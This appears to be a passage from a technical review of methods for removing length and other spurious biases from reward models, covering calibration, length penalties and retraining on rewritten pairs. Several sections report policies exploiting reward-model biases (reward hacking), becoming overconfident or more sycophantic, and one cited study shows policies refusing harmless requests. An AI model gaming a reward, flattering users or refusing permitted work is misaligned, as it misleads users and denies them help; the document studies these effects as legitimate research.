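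The RewardBench gains are harder to interpret because the benchmark favours short answers. The shorter answer is the correct choice 60% of the time, and about 90% of the time on the subset called Chat Hard. A calibration that went too far and made reward models prefer short answers could therefore raise their scores. The largest average gain came at $\gamma = 1.4$, which subtracts more than the whole curve.

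Huang and colleagues also calibrated for length and markdown formatting at once. This gained 2.58 points, less than calibrating for length alone. Calibrating for formatting alone gained 1.86 points. They suggest that the two features may be correlated, which their method does not address. They did not measure how calibrating for length changed the reward models' dependence on formatting.

### The same calibration in best-of-64 selection

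Lamparth and colleagues compared the calibration with deleting a length direction, using the five reward models from the previous section. Fein and colleagues report the same experiment. The two groups overlap and include the inventors of the deletion method, so they were testing a rival to their own method, but they used the calibration's standard settings.

A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. For AlpacaEval, the researchers fitted both corrections on 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others. They took the length direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt. These answers can differ in much more than length, unlike the rewritten maths solutions that Fein and colleagues used elsewhere.

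The calibration again passed the test it was designed for. Across all the AlpacaEval answers together, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The researchers also computed the correlation among the 64 answers to each prompt and averaged it over prompts. The next table gives these within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rate of the newly selected answers against those the unmodified reward model selected.

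| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction deleted | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
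| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |

After calibration, all four newer models had negative correlations, three of them larger in size than the original correlations. The average size across all five models rose from 0.103 to 0.116, whereas deletion reduced it to 0.035.

The calibration significantly lowered the win rate for two models, raised it for two and left Skywork-Llama-8B's almost unchanged. The differences are small, and the win rate's adjustment for length is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues mention a language model whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. A loss of one or two points could therefore come partly from the judge's length bias.

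The maths problems in GSM8K avoid this difficulty because each answer is either right or wrong. The researchers fitted the corrections on 512 problems and tested them on 807.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, direction deleted | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, calibrated | Accuracy, direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
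| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

Here the newer models' scores had been almost unrelated to length within each problem, but the calibration made them score long solutions higher. AllenAI's model lost 3.6 points of accuracy, or about 29 problems, while the other four changed by at most 0.6 points. Deletion raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

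A within-prompt correlation near zero does not guarantee better selections either, because it measures the length bias that affects selection, not the quality of the selected responses. Deletion almost eliminated the correlation for AllenAI's model on AlpacaEval, yet caused the largest loss in win rate in the experiment. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest length dependence after calibration and still improved slightly.

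### Two prompts are enough to reverse the preference

Suppose prompt A asks for a short explanation and prompt B for an essay. Each has two answers, with lengths in hundreds of words.

| Prompt | Length | Score | Score − 0.9 × length | Score − 0.5 × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A | 3 | 2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | −0.3 | 2.5 |

Within each prompt, the score rises by 0.5 for every hundred words. Between prompts it rises by 1, because the average essay is 400 words longer than the average explanation and scores 4 points higher. A line fitted to all four points combines these two effects and rises by 0.9 per hundred words. Subtracting it reduces the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.98 to zero. But within each prompt, the score now falls by 0.4 for every hundred words, almost as fast as it rose before, so the short answer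 scores higher under both prompts.

Subtracting the within-prompt slope of 0.5 makes the answers to each prompt tie, which is what a developer would want if selection should ignore length. But the pooled correlation is still 0.89, so a developer who used it to audit the corrections would reject this one and approve the other.

In general, let $s_W$ be the slope within prompts, $s_B$ the slope between prompt averages, and $V_W$ and $V_B$ the variances of length within and between prompts. The pooled slope is the average of $s_W$ and $s_B$ weighted by these variances, so the slope that remains within prompts after subtracting it is

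$$s_W - \frac{V_W s_W + V_B s_B}{V_W + V_B} = \frac{V_B}{V_W + V_B}\,(s_W - s_B).$$

This is zero only if the two slopes are equal or every prompt has the same average length. Otherwise, the calibrated score favours short answers when $s_B > s_W$ and long answers when $s_W > s_B$.

The between-prompt slope is also partly arbitrary, because preference training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. If both scores for prompt B were 8 points lower, the reward model would predict the same choices. But the pooled slope would be $-0.7$, and subtracting it would increase the reward for length within each prompt from 0.5 to 1.2 per hundred words.

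Both versions of the example resemble the experiment. On AlpacaEval, the pooled correlations were about three times as large as the within-prompt correlations, which calibration lowered in all five models. On GSM8K, the curves for the four newer models must have sloped mostly downwards, since subtracting them made the within-prompt correlations more positive. They probably sloped downwards because hard problems get long solutions and low scores.

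### Centred reliance

Centring the score and the features on each prompt's averages, as Lamparth and colleagues do in their regression, solves this problem. With $\bar r = r - \mathbb{E}[r \mid x]$ and $\bar\Phi = \Phi - \mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid x]$, where $\Phi$ is the list of features, the centred reliance is

$$g_{\text{cent}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Phi\bar\Phi^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\Phi\,\bar r\big].$$

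The free constant $b(x)$ cancels. The corrected reward is $r - g_{\text{cent},i}\,\phi_i$. Its centred reliance on the targeted feature is zero, and its centred reliance on every other feature is unchanged. In the two-prompt example, $g_{\text{cent}}$ is 0.5 in both versions.

If the ordinary reliance is large and the centred one is small, the dependence on length lies mostly in differences between prompts, which neither best-of-$N$ selection nor a policy can exploit. The centred version can't measure reliance on a feature that never varies within a prompt, and it gives one number for all prompts. If long answers score higher on half the prompts and lower on the other half, that number may be zero even though length affects every selection. The experiment did not include a centred version of the calibration, so we don't know how many of the losses centring would have prevented.

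Pooled scores do matter when a developer selects across prompts, for example to keep the best responses in a training set. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) kept the top 30% of responses from a large collection, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated reference answers to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but the selected responses were less helpful for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Score differences between prompts evidently contained information about quality. A developer filtering data this way also has reason to care about the pooled correlation with length.

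### Overcorrection or bias substitution

Three of the ten AlpacaEval comparisons show a significant loss: calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B, and both methods on AllenAI's model. If the win rate is a fair measure of true reward, each loss is either overcorrection or bias substitution. The researchers did not measure whether the selected answers also changed in confidence, agreement with the user or formatting, which would be needed to distinguish the two. Without those measurements, the apparent successes are also uncertain, because the win rate can improve even as selection shifts towards another bias.

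Weaker optimisation explained some of the harm from subtraction in the three-feature model, but it can't explain the losses here, because best-of-$N$ selection doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores.

An easy next step would be to rate the selected answers for confidence before and after each correction. Calibration shifted preferences towards shorter answers on AlpacaEval and, in the newer models, towards longer ones on GSM8K. If the shorter candidates are also more confident, confidence should rise in the first case and fall in the second.

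It is also unclear whether a weaker correction would have avoided the losses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting different fractions of the estimated term and measuring true reward each time. If some fraction improves on the original, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed useful information at any strength. They did not run this test on the calibration, which they kept at $\gamma = 1$.

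*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows that the strength of a correction can matter a great deal when a policy trains on the corrected reward. The reward came from a critic, a network that estimates how well a response will turn out, and this critic favoured short responses. Training on the uncorrected score made responses 35.2% shorter. With progressively stronger corrections for length, response length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and, at full strength, +33.6%, so the full correction lengthened responses almost as much as the original bias had shortened them.

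## A length penalty that made a language model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also stated higher confidence and got fewer open-ended questions right. The selection experiments corrected reward models for length but did not measure how confident the selected answers sounded.

### Three penalties, twelve runs

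The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five from the previous two sections. Lamparth and colleagues deducted a fixed charge per token from each score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained with four random seeds at each value. The reward model stayed frozen. As with any subtraction, the reliance on other features stays the same, so any side effect has to show up in the policy's answers.

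Lamparth and colleagues trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They used groups of four, a KL coefficient of 0.02 and 600 training steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They cut responses off at 256 tokens during training.

They then tested the policies on new material:

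- Length is the average over four responses to each of 50 new UltraFeedback prompts.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The policy answered 1,000 of its questions with a single letter.
- TriviaQA consists of open-ended quiz questions. For 1,000 of them, the policy gave an answer together with the probability that it was correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers.
- The AUROC (the AUC described earlier) measures how well the stated probability separates correct TriviaQA answers from wrong ones.
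- Calibration error is the average difference between stated probability and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bins by stated probability.
- For sycophancy, a user questioned the policy's answers to 500 questions, with two attempts at each. The flip rate is the share of correct answers that then became wrong.

The brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
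|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
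| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Flip rate | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At $\lambda = 8$, the changes in length, confidence, TriviaQA accuracy, AUROC and calibration error are all statistically significant. MMLU accuracy and the flip rate show no clear trend. Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true reward and confidence as a spurious feature, so they classify the result as harmful bias substitution.

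Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points at $\lambda = 0$ and by 43 at $\lambda = 8$. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher stated confidence accounts for the other 4. Adjusting the stated probabilities afterwards could reduce the calibration error but not restore the AUROC, which depends only on the order of those probabilities.

The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. With 1,000 questions, sampling error for a single run is about three points either way, so an interval from 0.29 to 0.52 means the four seeds gave very different results. The averages are also slightly inconsistent. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers, yet at $\lambda = 8$ it is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43. The two figures probably cover slightly different answers, which would happen if some responses stated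 no usable probability and were counted as wrong. In that case, part of the accuracy loss would come from responses that didn't follow the requested format. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals either, though they think an increase in refusals is unlikely.

### Why shorter answers might be more confident

Reward models already score hedged answers lower. The proposed mechanism is that a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop hedges, because they take up tokens. Lamparth and colleagues also cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they qualify and elaborate more. Confident answers would then tend to be shorter, and the drift formula predicts that penalising length raises confidence when the two are negatively correlated.

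That formula assumed normally distributed features, but the rule about signs holds more generally. The ideal optimum for a given penalty is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, n(y)/100}{\beta}\right).$$

Raising $\lambda$ slightly changes the logarithm of each response's probability in proportion to $-(n - \mathbb{E}[n])$, so the average of any feature $c$ changes at the rate

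$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c] = -\frac{1}{100\,\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(c, n).$$

The covariance is over the policy's answers to the same prompt, averaged across prompts. If $c$ is confidence, then confidence rises when more confident answers tend to be shorter. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, accuracy falls when correct answers tend to be longer. Both conditions are plausible, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure either.

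This formula also doesn't directly explain the TriviaQA results, because the policy was never trained on requests for a probability. Writing "90%" takes no more tokens than "60%", so the penalty can't favour higher numbers directly. The higher numbers must have carried over from some change in how the policy answers ordinary prompts. A more assertive style is the obvious candidate, but Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how assertive its ordinary answers were.

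### The missing control run

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Their main evidence is that confidence, accuracy and AUROC all stayed at their original levels when they trained against the same reward model without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$). This shows that the penalty was necessary for the harm, but not that the reward model's preference for confidence was also necessary.

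In the three-feature model, the policy's mean confidence is $(b + a\rho_{12})/\beta$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights on length and confidence and $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between the two features. If $b$ is positive and $\rho_{12}$ negative, the reward for length can cancel out the reward for confidence. That would explain why confidence stayed flat at $\lambda = 0$ while answers grew from 192 to 204 tokens. A length penalty would then remove this offset and let the reward for confidence take effect. But in this model a penalty of size $k$ changes mean confidence by $-k\rho_{12}/\beta$ whatever the value of $b$, so confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model gave it no weight.

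The penalty may have strengthened the effect of a bias towards confidence already in the reward model, or it may have cut hedges and useful content by itself. Training the same policy with the length penalty as its only reward would distinguish these explanations. Nothing in that reward favours good answers, so the run would need a larger $\beta$ or an early stop to keep answers near 170 tokens. If confidence and accuracy shifted as before, the penalty alone would be enough to explain the change. If they stayed near their original levels, the reward model must have contributed.

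A second control could keep the reward model but delete its hedging direction, as Fein and colleagues did. If the penalty still raised confidence by the same amount, the reward model's lower scores for hedging would not be the cause. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a different test, regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence across the policy's answers, with length held fixed. This could show that the reward model scores confident answers higher among these answers, but not that those higher scores caused the shift.

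The strength of the penalty also matters. At $\lambda = 4$, answers averaged 188 tokens, close to the original 192, so the penalty roughly cancelled the lengthening caused by the reward model. The changes in confidence and accuracy were at most borderline significant. The clear damage came at $\lambda = 8$, which made answers shorter than before training. That penalty probably reversed the total reward's reliance on length, so the policy was responding to a new preference for short answers. Lamparth and colleagues treat $\lambda = 4$ as an intermediate point where four seeds were too few to detect the effect, which is also possible.

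Confidence may not be the only feature involved. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit of the same reward model, which found that it gives answers higher scores for fabricated quotations and invented supporting details. A policy that learned to produce these could become less accurate even if it hedged as much as before.

### Length penalties without a learned preference

The training of reasoning models comes close to the missing control. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often penalise its length to save computation. The rest of the reward usually comes from checking the final answer, so no reward model can favour a confident tone.

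*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tests such a penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, also with GRPO. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, solutions to GSM8K maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy also fell on the three other maths benchmarks, for example from 97.8% to 83.9% on the easiest one.

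The policy's average reward on GSM8K rose from $0.539 - 0.392 = 0.147$ to $0.356 - 0.147 = 0.209$, because using fewer tokens raised the reward by more than the lost correct answers lowered it. A length penalty can therefore lower accuracy substantially even when there is no learned preference for it to redirect. However, the experiment did not measure confidence, and the comparison with TriviaQA is loose because maths problems require intermediate steps.

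*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) examines which answers the length penalty should apply to. Every run rewarded correct answers for being short, and some runs also penalised incorrect answers for being long, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. All the runs with the penalty on incorrect answers eventually collapsed: their reasoning became very short, and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. The runs without that penalty did not collapse.

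A weight of 0.01 does the same damage as one ten times larger, likely because GRPO compares responses only within their group. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and the shortest wrong answer gets the highest reward. GRPO in its usual form also divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight in such a group. The policy then learns to write short responses to hard problems, which need the most reasoning.

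Simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, even when the penalty applies only to correct answers. The standard reward described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) has this form, giving $1 - \gamma n$ for a correct answer of $n$ tokens and 0 for a wrong one.

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the basic problem with a length penalty in a model that generates queries for a recommendation system. Some responses are short because the request was easy to interpret, others because the model ignored its input and fell back on a common query. A length penalty rewards both equally. As training with the penalty continued, the model lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries tied to the input. If something similar happened to the Llama policy, it would make more wrong guesses without stating lower confidence, as in the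 TriviaQA figures. This explanation is speculative, but it doesn't require the reward model to favor confident answers.

Few studies of shorter reasoning measure anything beyond accuracy and length. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested models with compressed reasoning for safety, resistance to hallucination and robustness across languages. Compression often made models worse on these measures, and which ones declined depended on the compression method. They also used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) that shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses, so shortening reasoning doesn't have to cause losses as large as the other methods did.

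A length penalty can even help. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without one, a model's final answers quickly grew longer while its reasoning stayed about the same length, a sign that it was exploiting a reward for long answers. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter.

### The same penalty in direct preference optimization

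DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, and $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ serves as its implicit reward. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add a length penalty to this method. They replace the reward $r$ by $r - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. With $\alpha = \lambda/100$ and the same reward, the ideal policy is the same $\pi_\lambda$ as in the GRPO experiment. Solving its formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives the training loss

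$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)\right).$$

The last term is negative when the chosen response is shorter, so these pairs have more influence on training and pairs with a longer chosen response have less.

Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers in these datasets are only about three or four tokens longer on average than the rejected ones, yet ordinary DPO made the model's answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the penalty, the model's answers stayed close to their length before DPO.

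GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the chosen answers in the data. At the same $\beta$, the penalty slightly improved the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, and Park and colleagues describe neither change as significant. Lamparth and colleagues disagree about summaries at $\beta = 0.05$, where they read a fall in the win rate from about 56% to 45% with the weaker penalty and to 44% with the stronger one, and estimate that the fall is significant. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which may explain some of that fall. The widely quoted gains of 15 to 20 points come from comparing policies that have different values of $\beta$ but give answers of similar length.

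After the penalty, the implicit reward still depended on length, but mostly on the policies' own answers. On the preference data, Park and colleagues found little or no correlation with length, and a negative one under strong penalties. On the policies' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues put the figure at 19% to 37% for 11 of the 12 penalised settings. By either estimate, an audit on the preference data would have missed most of the dependence.

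Park and colleagues did not measure confidence, sycophancy or any other off-target feature. They acknowledge that a length penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting something else.

### Caution in place of verbosity

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, saw signs of this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used a penalty that Singhal and colleagues had proposed:

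$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)s.$$

Here $s$ is a running average of the standard deviation of the rewards, and $N$ is 250 tokens for dialogue and 100 for summaries. The penalty per token is $s/N$, so it scales with the spread of the rewards.

For each of three language models, GPT-4 compared the policy's answers at several points during training with those the model gave before reinforcement learning. With ordinary PPO, the policy's answers got much worse late in training. The length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined near the end. Miao and colleagues attribute this decline to behaviors that a length penalty doesn't address, such as excessive caution, and give examples of policies refusing harmless requests.

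Lamparth and colleagues count this as earlier evidence that pressure moves to an untargeted feature. The evidence is weak, because Miao and colleagues did not compare how often the policies refused with and without the length penalty. Plain PPO may have produced as many refusals, in which case the penalty removed one problem and left another unchanged. Miao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty as a separate baseline, so the runs with a length penalty apparently did not include one. Some late decline is to be expected without a KL penalty.

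Still, refusals are usually short, so a length penalty would favour them. The same mechanism may have raised confidence in the GRPO experiment, although caution is close to the opposite of confidence. A length penalty favours whatever traits short answers tend to have, and those can differ between policies and kinds of prompt.

### Short answers that take the user's side

Sycophancy may be another such feature. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 open-ended responses that eight language models gave to posts on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so a response that endorses the poster's behaviour is probably sycophantic. An AI judge had marked whether each response endorsed the poster, and each model had also given a separate one-word verdict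 on the poster.

Responses that endorsed the author were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for the model and the post. The difference was 73.3 characters after adjusting for the model alone. Endorsing responses were shorter on average for six of the eight models.

Models whose verdicts declared the author not at fault wrote responses only 15 characters shorter, and the interval, from 30.3 characters shorter to 0.3 longer, includes zero. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on just 72.1% of responses. The judge's label is more relevant because it describes the response whose length was measured, whereas the verdict came from a separate query. Lamparth and colleagues say in their conference abstract that the coupling reverses direction when human and AI judges disagree. The full analysis gives little support for this, since neither label comes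 from a human and the verdicts have no reliable relationship with length.

If endorsing answers are also the shorter ones among a policy's responses to the same post, a length penalty should make the policy more sycophantic. The Reddit data can't show whether they are, because each model answered each post only once. The 124.5-character difference therefore comes from comparing different models or posts, while drift depends on how one policy's answers to the same prompt vary. Sampling many answers per post from a single model would measure that variation.

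The GRPO experiment found no clear change in sycophancy, but it measured sycophancy by how often the policy gives up a correct answer when a user questions it, which is quite different from siding with someone who behaved badly. The untrained model also gave up 65% of its correct answers, which left limited room for an increase.

Lamparth and colleagues cite other evidence that links sycophancy to both shorter and longer responses. In one experiment, fine-tuning models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their responses from 877 to 734 characters. In another, a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers also became more sycophantic. A length penalty might therefore increase sycophancy in the first setting and reduce it in the second.

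## Retraining on pairs that differ in one feature

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the winner. Retraining may also change the model's weights on features that the new comparisons do not cover.

### Five features, fine-tuned one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 100 questions, meant to differ only in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

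Skew is how often a model prefers the answer with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Skew averaged above 60%, and miscalibration averaged 39.4%. The features had a mean correlation of −0.12 with human choices but +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. Some of the bias was already in the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time.

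To reduce the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, then fine-tuned four reward models to prefer the chosen answer to the rewritten one. They did this separately for each feature, with 500 to 1,000 examples, and once for length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 examples of each. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

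| Feature | Skew, single | Skew, joint | Miscalibration, single | Miscalibration, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −14.9 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | about −24 | −17.0 | −15.1 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | about −22 | −22.7 | −17.9 |
| Structure | −10.0 | – | +4.7 | – |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | – | +3.8 | – |

Joint training worked about as well as separate training for length and jargon and somewhat less well for vagueness, but it used fewer examples per feature. RewardBench scores hardly changed under either method.

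Miscalibration rose for structure and sycophancy, though neither increase was statistically significant. Before retraining, the models preferred structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often, so reducing those preferences moved the models away from human judgment. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this drop below the human level overcorrection.

The results do not show whether fine-tuning against length strengthened or weakened the models' preference for jargon. Each model has five fine-tuned versions that could be tested on all five sets of test pairs, but the paper reports each version's result only for the feature it was fine-tuned against. The other 20 results per model would need no new data.

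### What a pair can constrain

A small example shows what those twenty results might look like. Suppose annotators reward length with weight $a = 1$ and confidence with weight $b = 0.5$, and the two features have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. Quality is uncorrelated with both, so its weight stays fixed. As before, a least-squares fit represents training.

The developer now adds pairs labelled as ties. If the answers in a tie differ by $d_1$ in length and $d_2$ in confidence, the fit has an extra penalty of $(a'd_1 + b'd_2)^2$, where $a'$ and $b'$ are the new weights. If the ties differ only in length, by one standard deviation, and carry $\kappa$ times the weight of the original data, the solution is

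$$a' = a\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\kappa}, \qquad b' = b + \rho\,(a - a').$$

The weight on confidence rises by $\rho$ times the drop in the weight on length. With unlimited ties, this becomes the earlier formula for refitting without length. The table compares these pairs with ties in which both features vary.

| Added ties | Weights on length, confidence at $\kappa = 0.75$ | With unlimited ties |
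|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| Differ only in length | 0.5, 0.75 | 0, 1 |
| The longer answer is always equally more confident | 0.625, 0.125 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| Length and confidence vary independently | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

A length-only tie constrains only the weight on length. A tie in which both features rise together requires only that $a' + b' = 0$, which the fit can meet by rewarding length and penalising confidence. The model would then pass a test on more ties of the same kind while still relying on both features. To bring both weights to zero, the feature differences within the ties must span two independent directions. With ten spurious features, they must span ten.

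In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, the answer with the feature is always rejected rather than tied with the other answer. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the weight on the feature becomes more negative, so training can push the weight below zero. This may be why the method overshot for structure and sycophancy.

### Rewriting for length also changes tone

Rewrites rarely change only the intended feature, although this method assumes that they do. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer states that exercise improves health. The longer version says that people "may experience" benefits, mentions cortisol levels and recommends 30 minutes of exercise a day. The pair differs in hedging, jargon and content as well as length.

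*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction that Bharadwaj and colleagues use for their test pairs. A language model rewrites the answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The method compares the two rewrites without using the original answer. If the rewriter fixes typos every time, both rewrites contain the fixes, so their effect on the score cancels.

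Reber and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the feature's effect on the reward under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the reward must be the sum of their contribution and that of the other features. Typo correction plausibly meets the first assumption, but changes in tone often don't, because a rewriter may add hedges when lengthening an answer and remove them when shortening it.

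Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points per unit of length, 1 per unit of confidence and 0.4 per unit of polish, so the true effect of one unit of length is 0.5. Rewriting an answer to be one unit longer also removes 0.3 units of confidence and adds one unit of polish, so the score rises by $0.5 - 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.6$. Rewriting it again to its original length restores the confidence but keeps the polish, so the scores of the two rewrites differ by $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. Comparing the two rewrites removes the error from polish but not the error from confidence. The estimate gets worse because the two errors had partly offset each other.

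Double rewriting thus works best for side effects unrelated to the targeted feature, and it can miss the correlated features that matter for bias substitution. The same problem affects training. If a developer labels these two rewrites as a tie, the model learns $a' = 0.3b'$, so if it rewards confidence, it still rewards length too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote their training examples only once, so side effects of the rewriting went into the fine-tuning data. A rejected answer that GPT-4o made vaguer may also have become longer, in which case training against vagueness would reduce the weight on length too. This is the opposite of the transfer in the worked example, so it is hard to guess the direction of the unmeasured cross-effects. The structure test pairs may also have a problem. The appendix gives the sycophancy prompt for their second rewrite, which is for removing agreeable language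 and doesn't mention lists. This is probably a copying error, but if the experiment used that prompt, both answers in those pairs may have been structured.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid rewriting by reusing answers from elsewhere in the dataset. They distinguish quality, which depends on the prompt, from artifacts such as length and formatting, which belong to the answer alone. For each training pair they draw two other pairs at random, which gives one prompt, two answers written for it and four borrowed ones. Two rules label the new comparisons:

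- An answer written for the prompt beats any borrowed answer, even if annotators had originally rejected it. This gives eight comparisons.
- Two borrowed answers tie, which gives six more.

Over the whole dataset, each answer wins four times on its own prompt and loses four times on other prompts. The average difference between winners and losers in the eight-comparison group is therefore exactly zero for every feature that depends only on the answer, including features nobody has identified. Singhal and colleagues earlier used a simpler version of this idea, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that it works.

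Using all fourteen comparisons would have made the dataset fifteen times as large. Liu and colleagues took a random half of them and kept those where the original reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The filter upsets the exact balance, because a model that favors long answers has its largest errors when the borrowed answer is long. Chosen answers therefore ended up slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

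| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With borrowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best-of-64: length-controlled win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Best-of-64: characters per answer | 2,992 | 1,770 |
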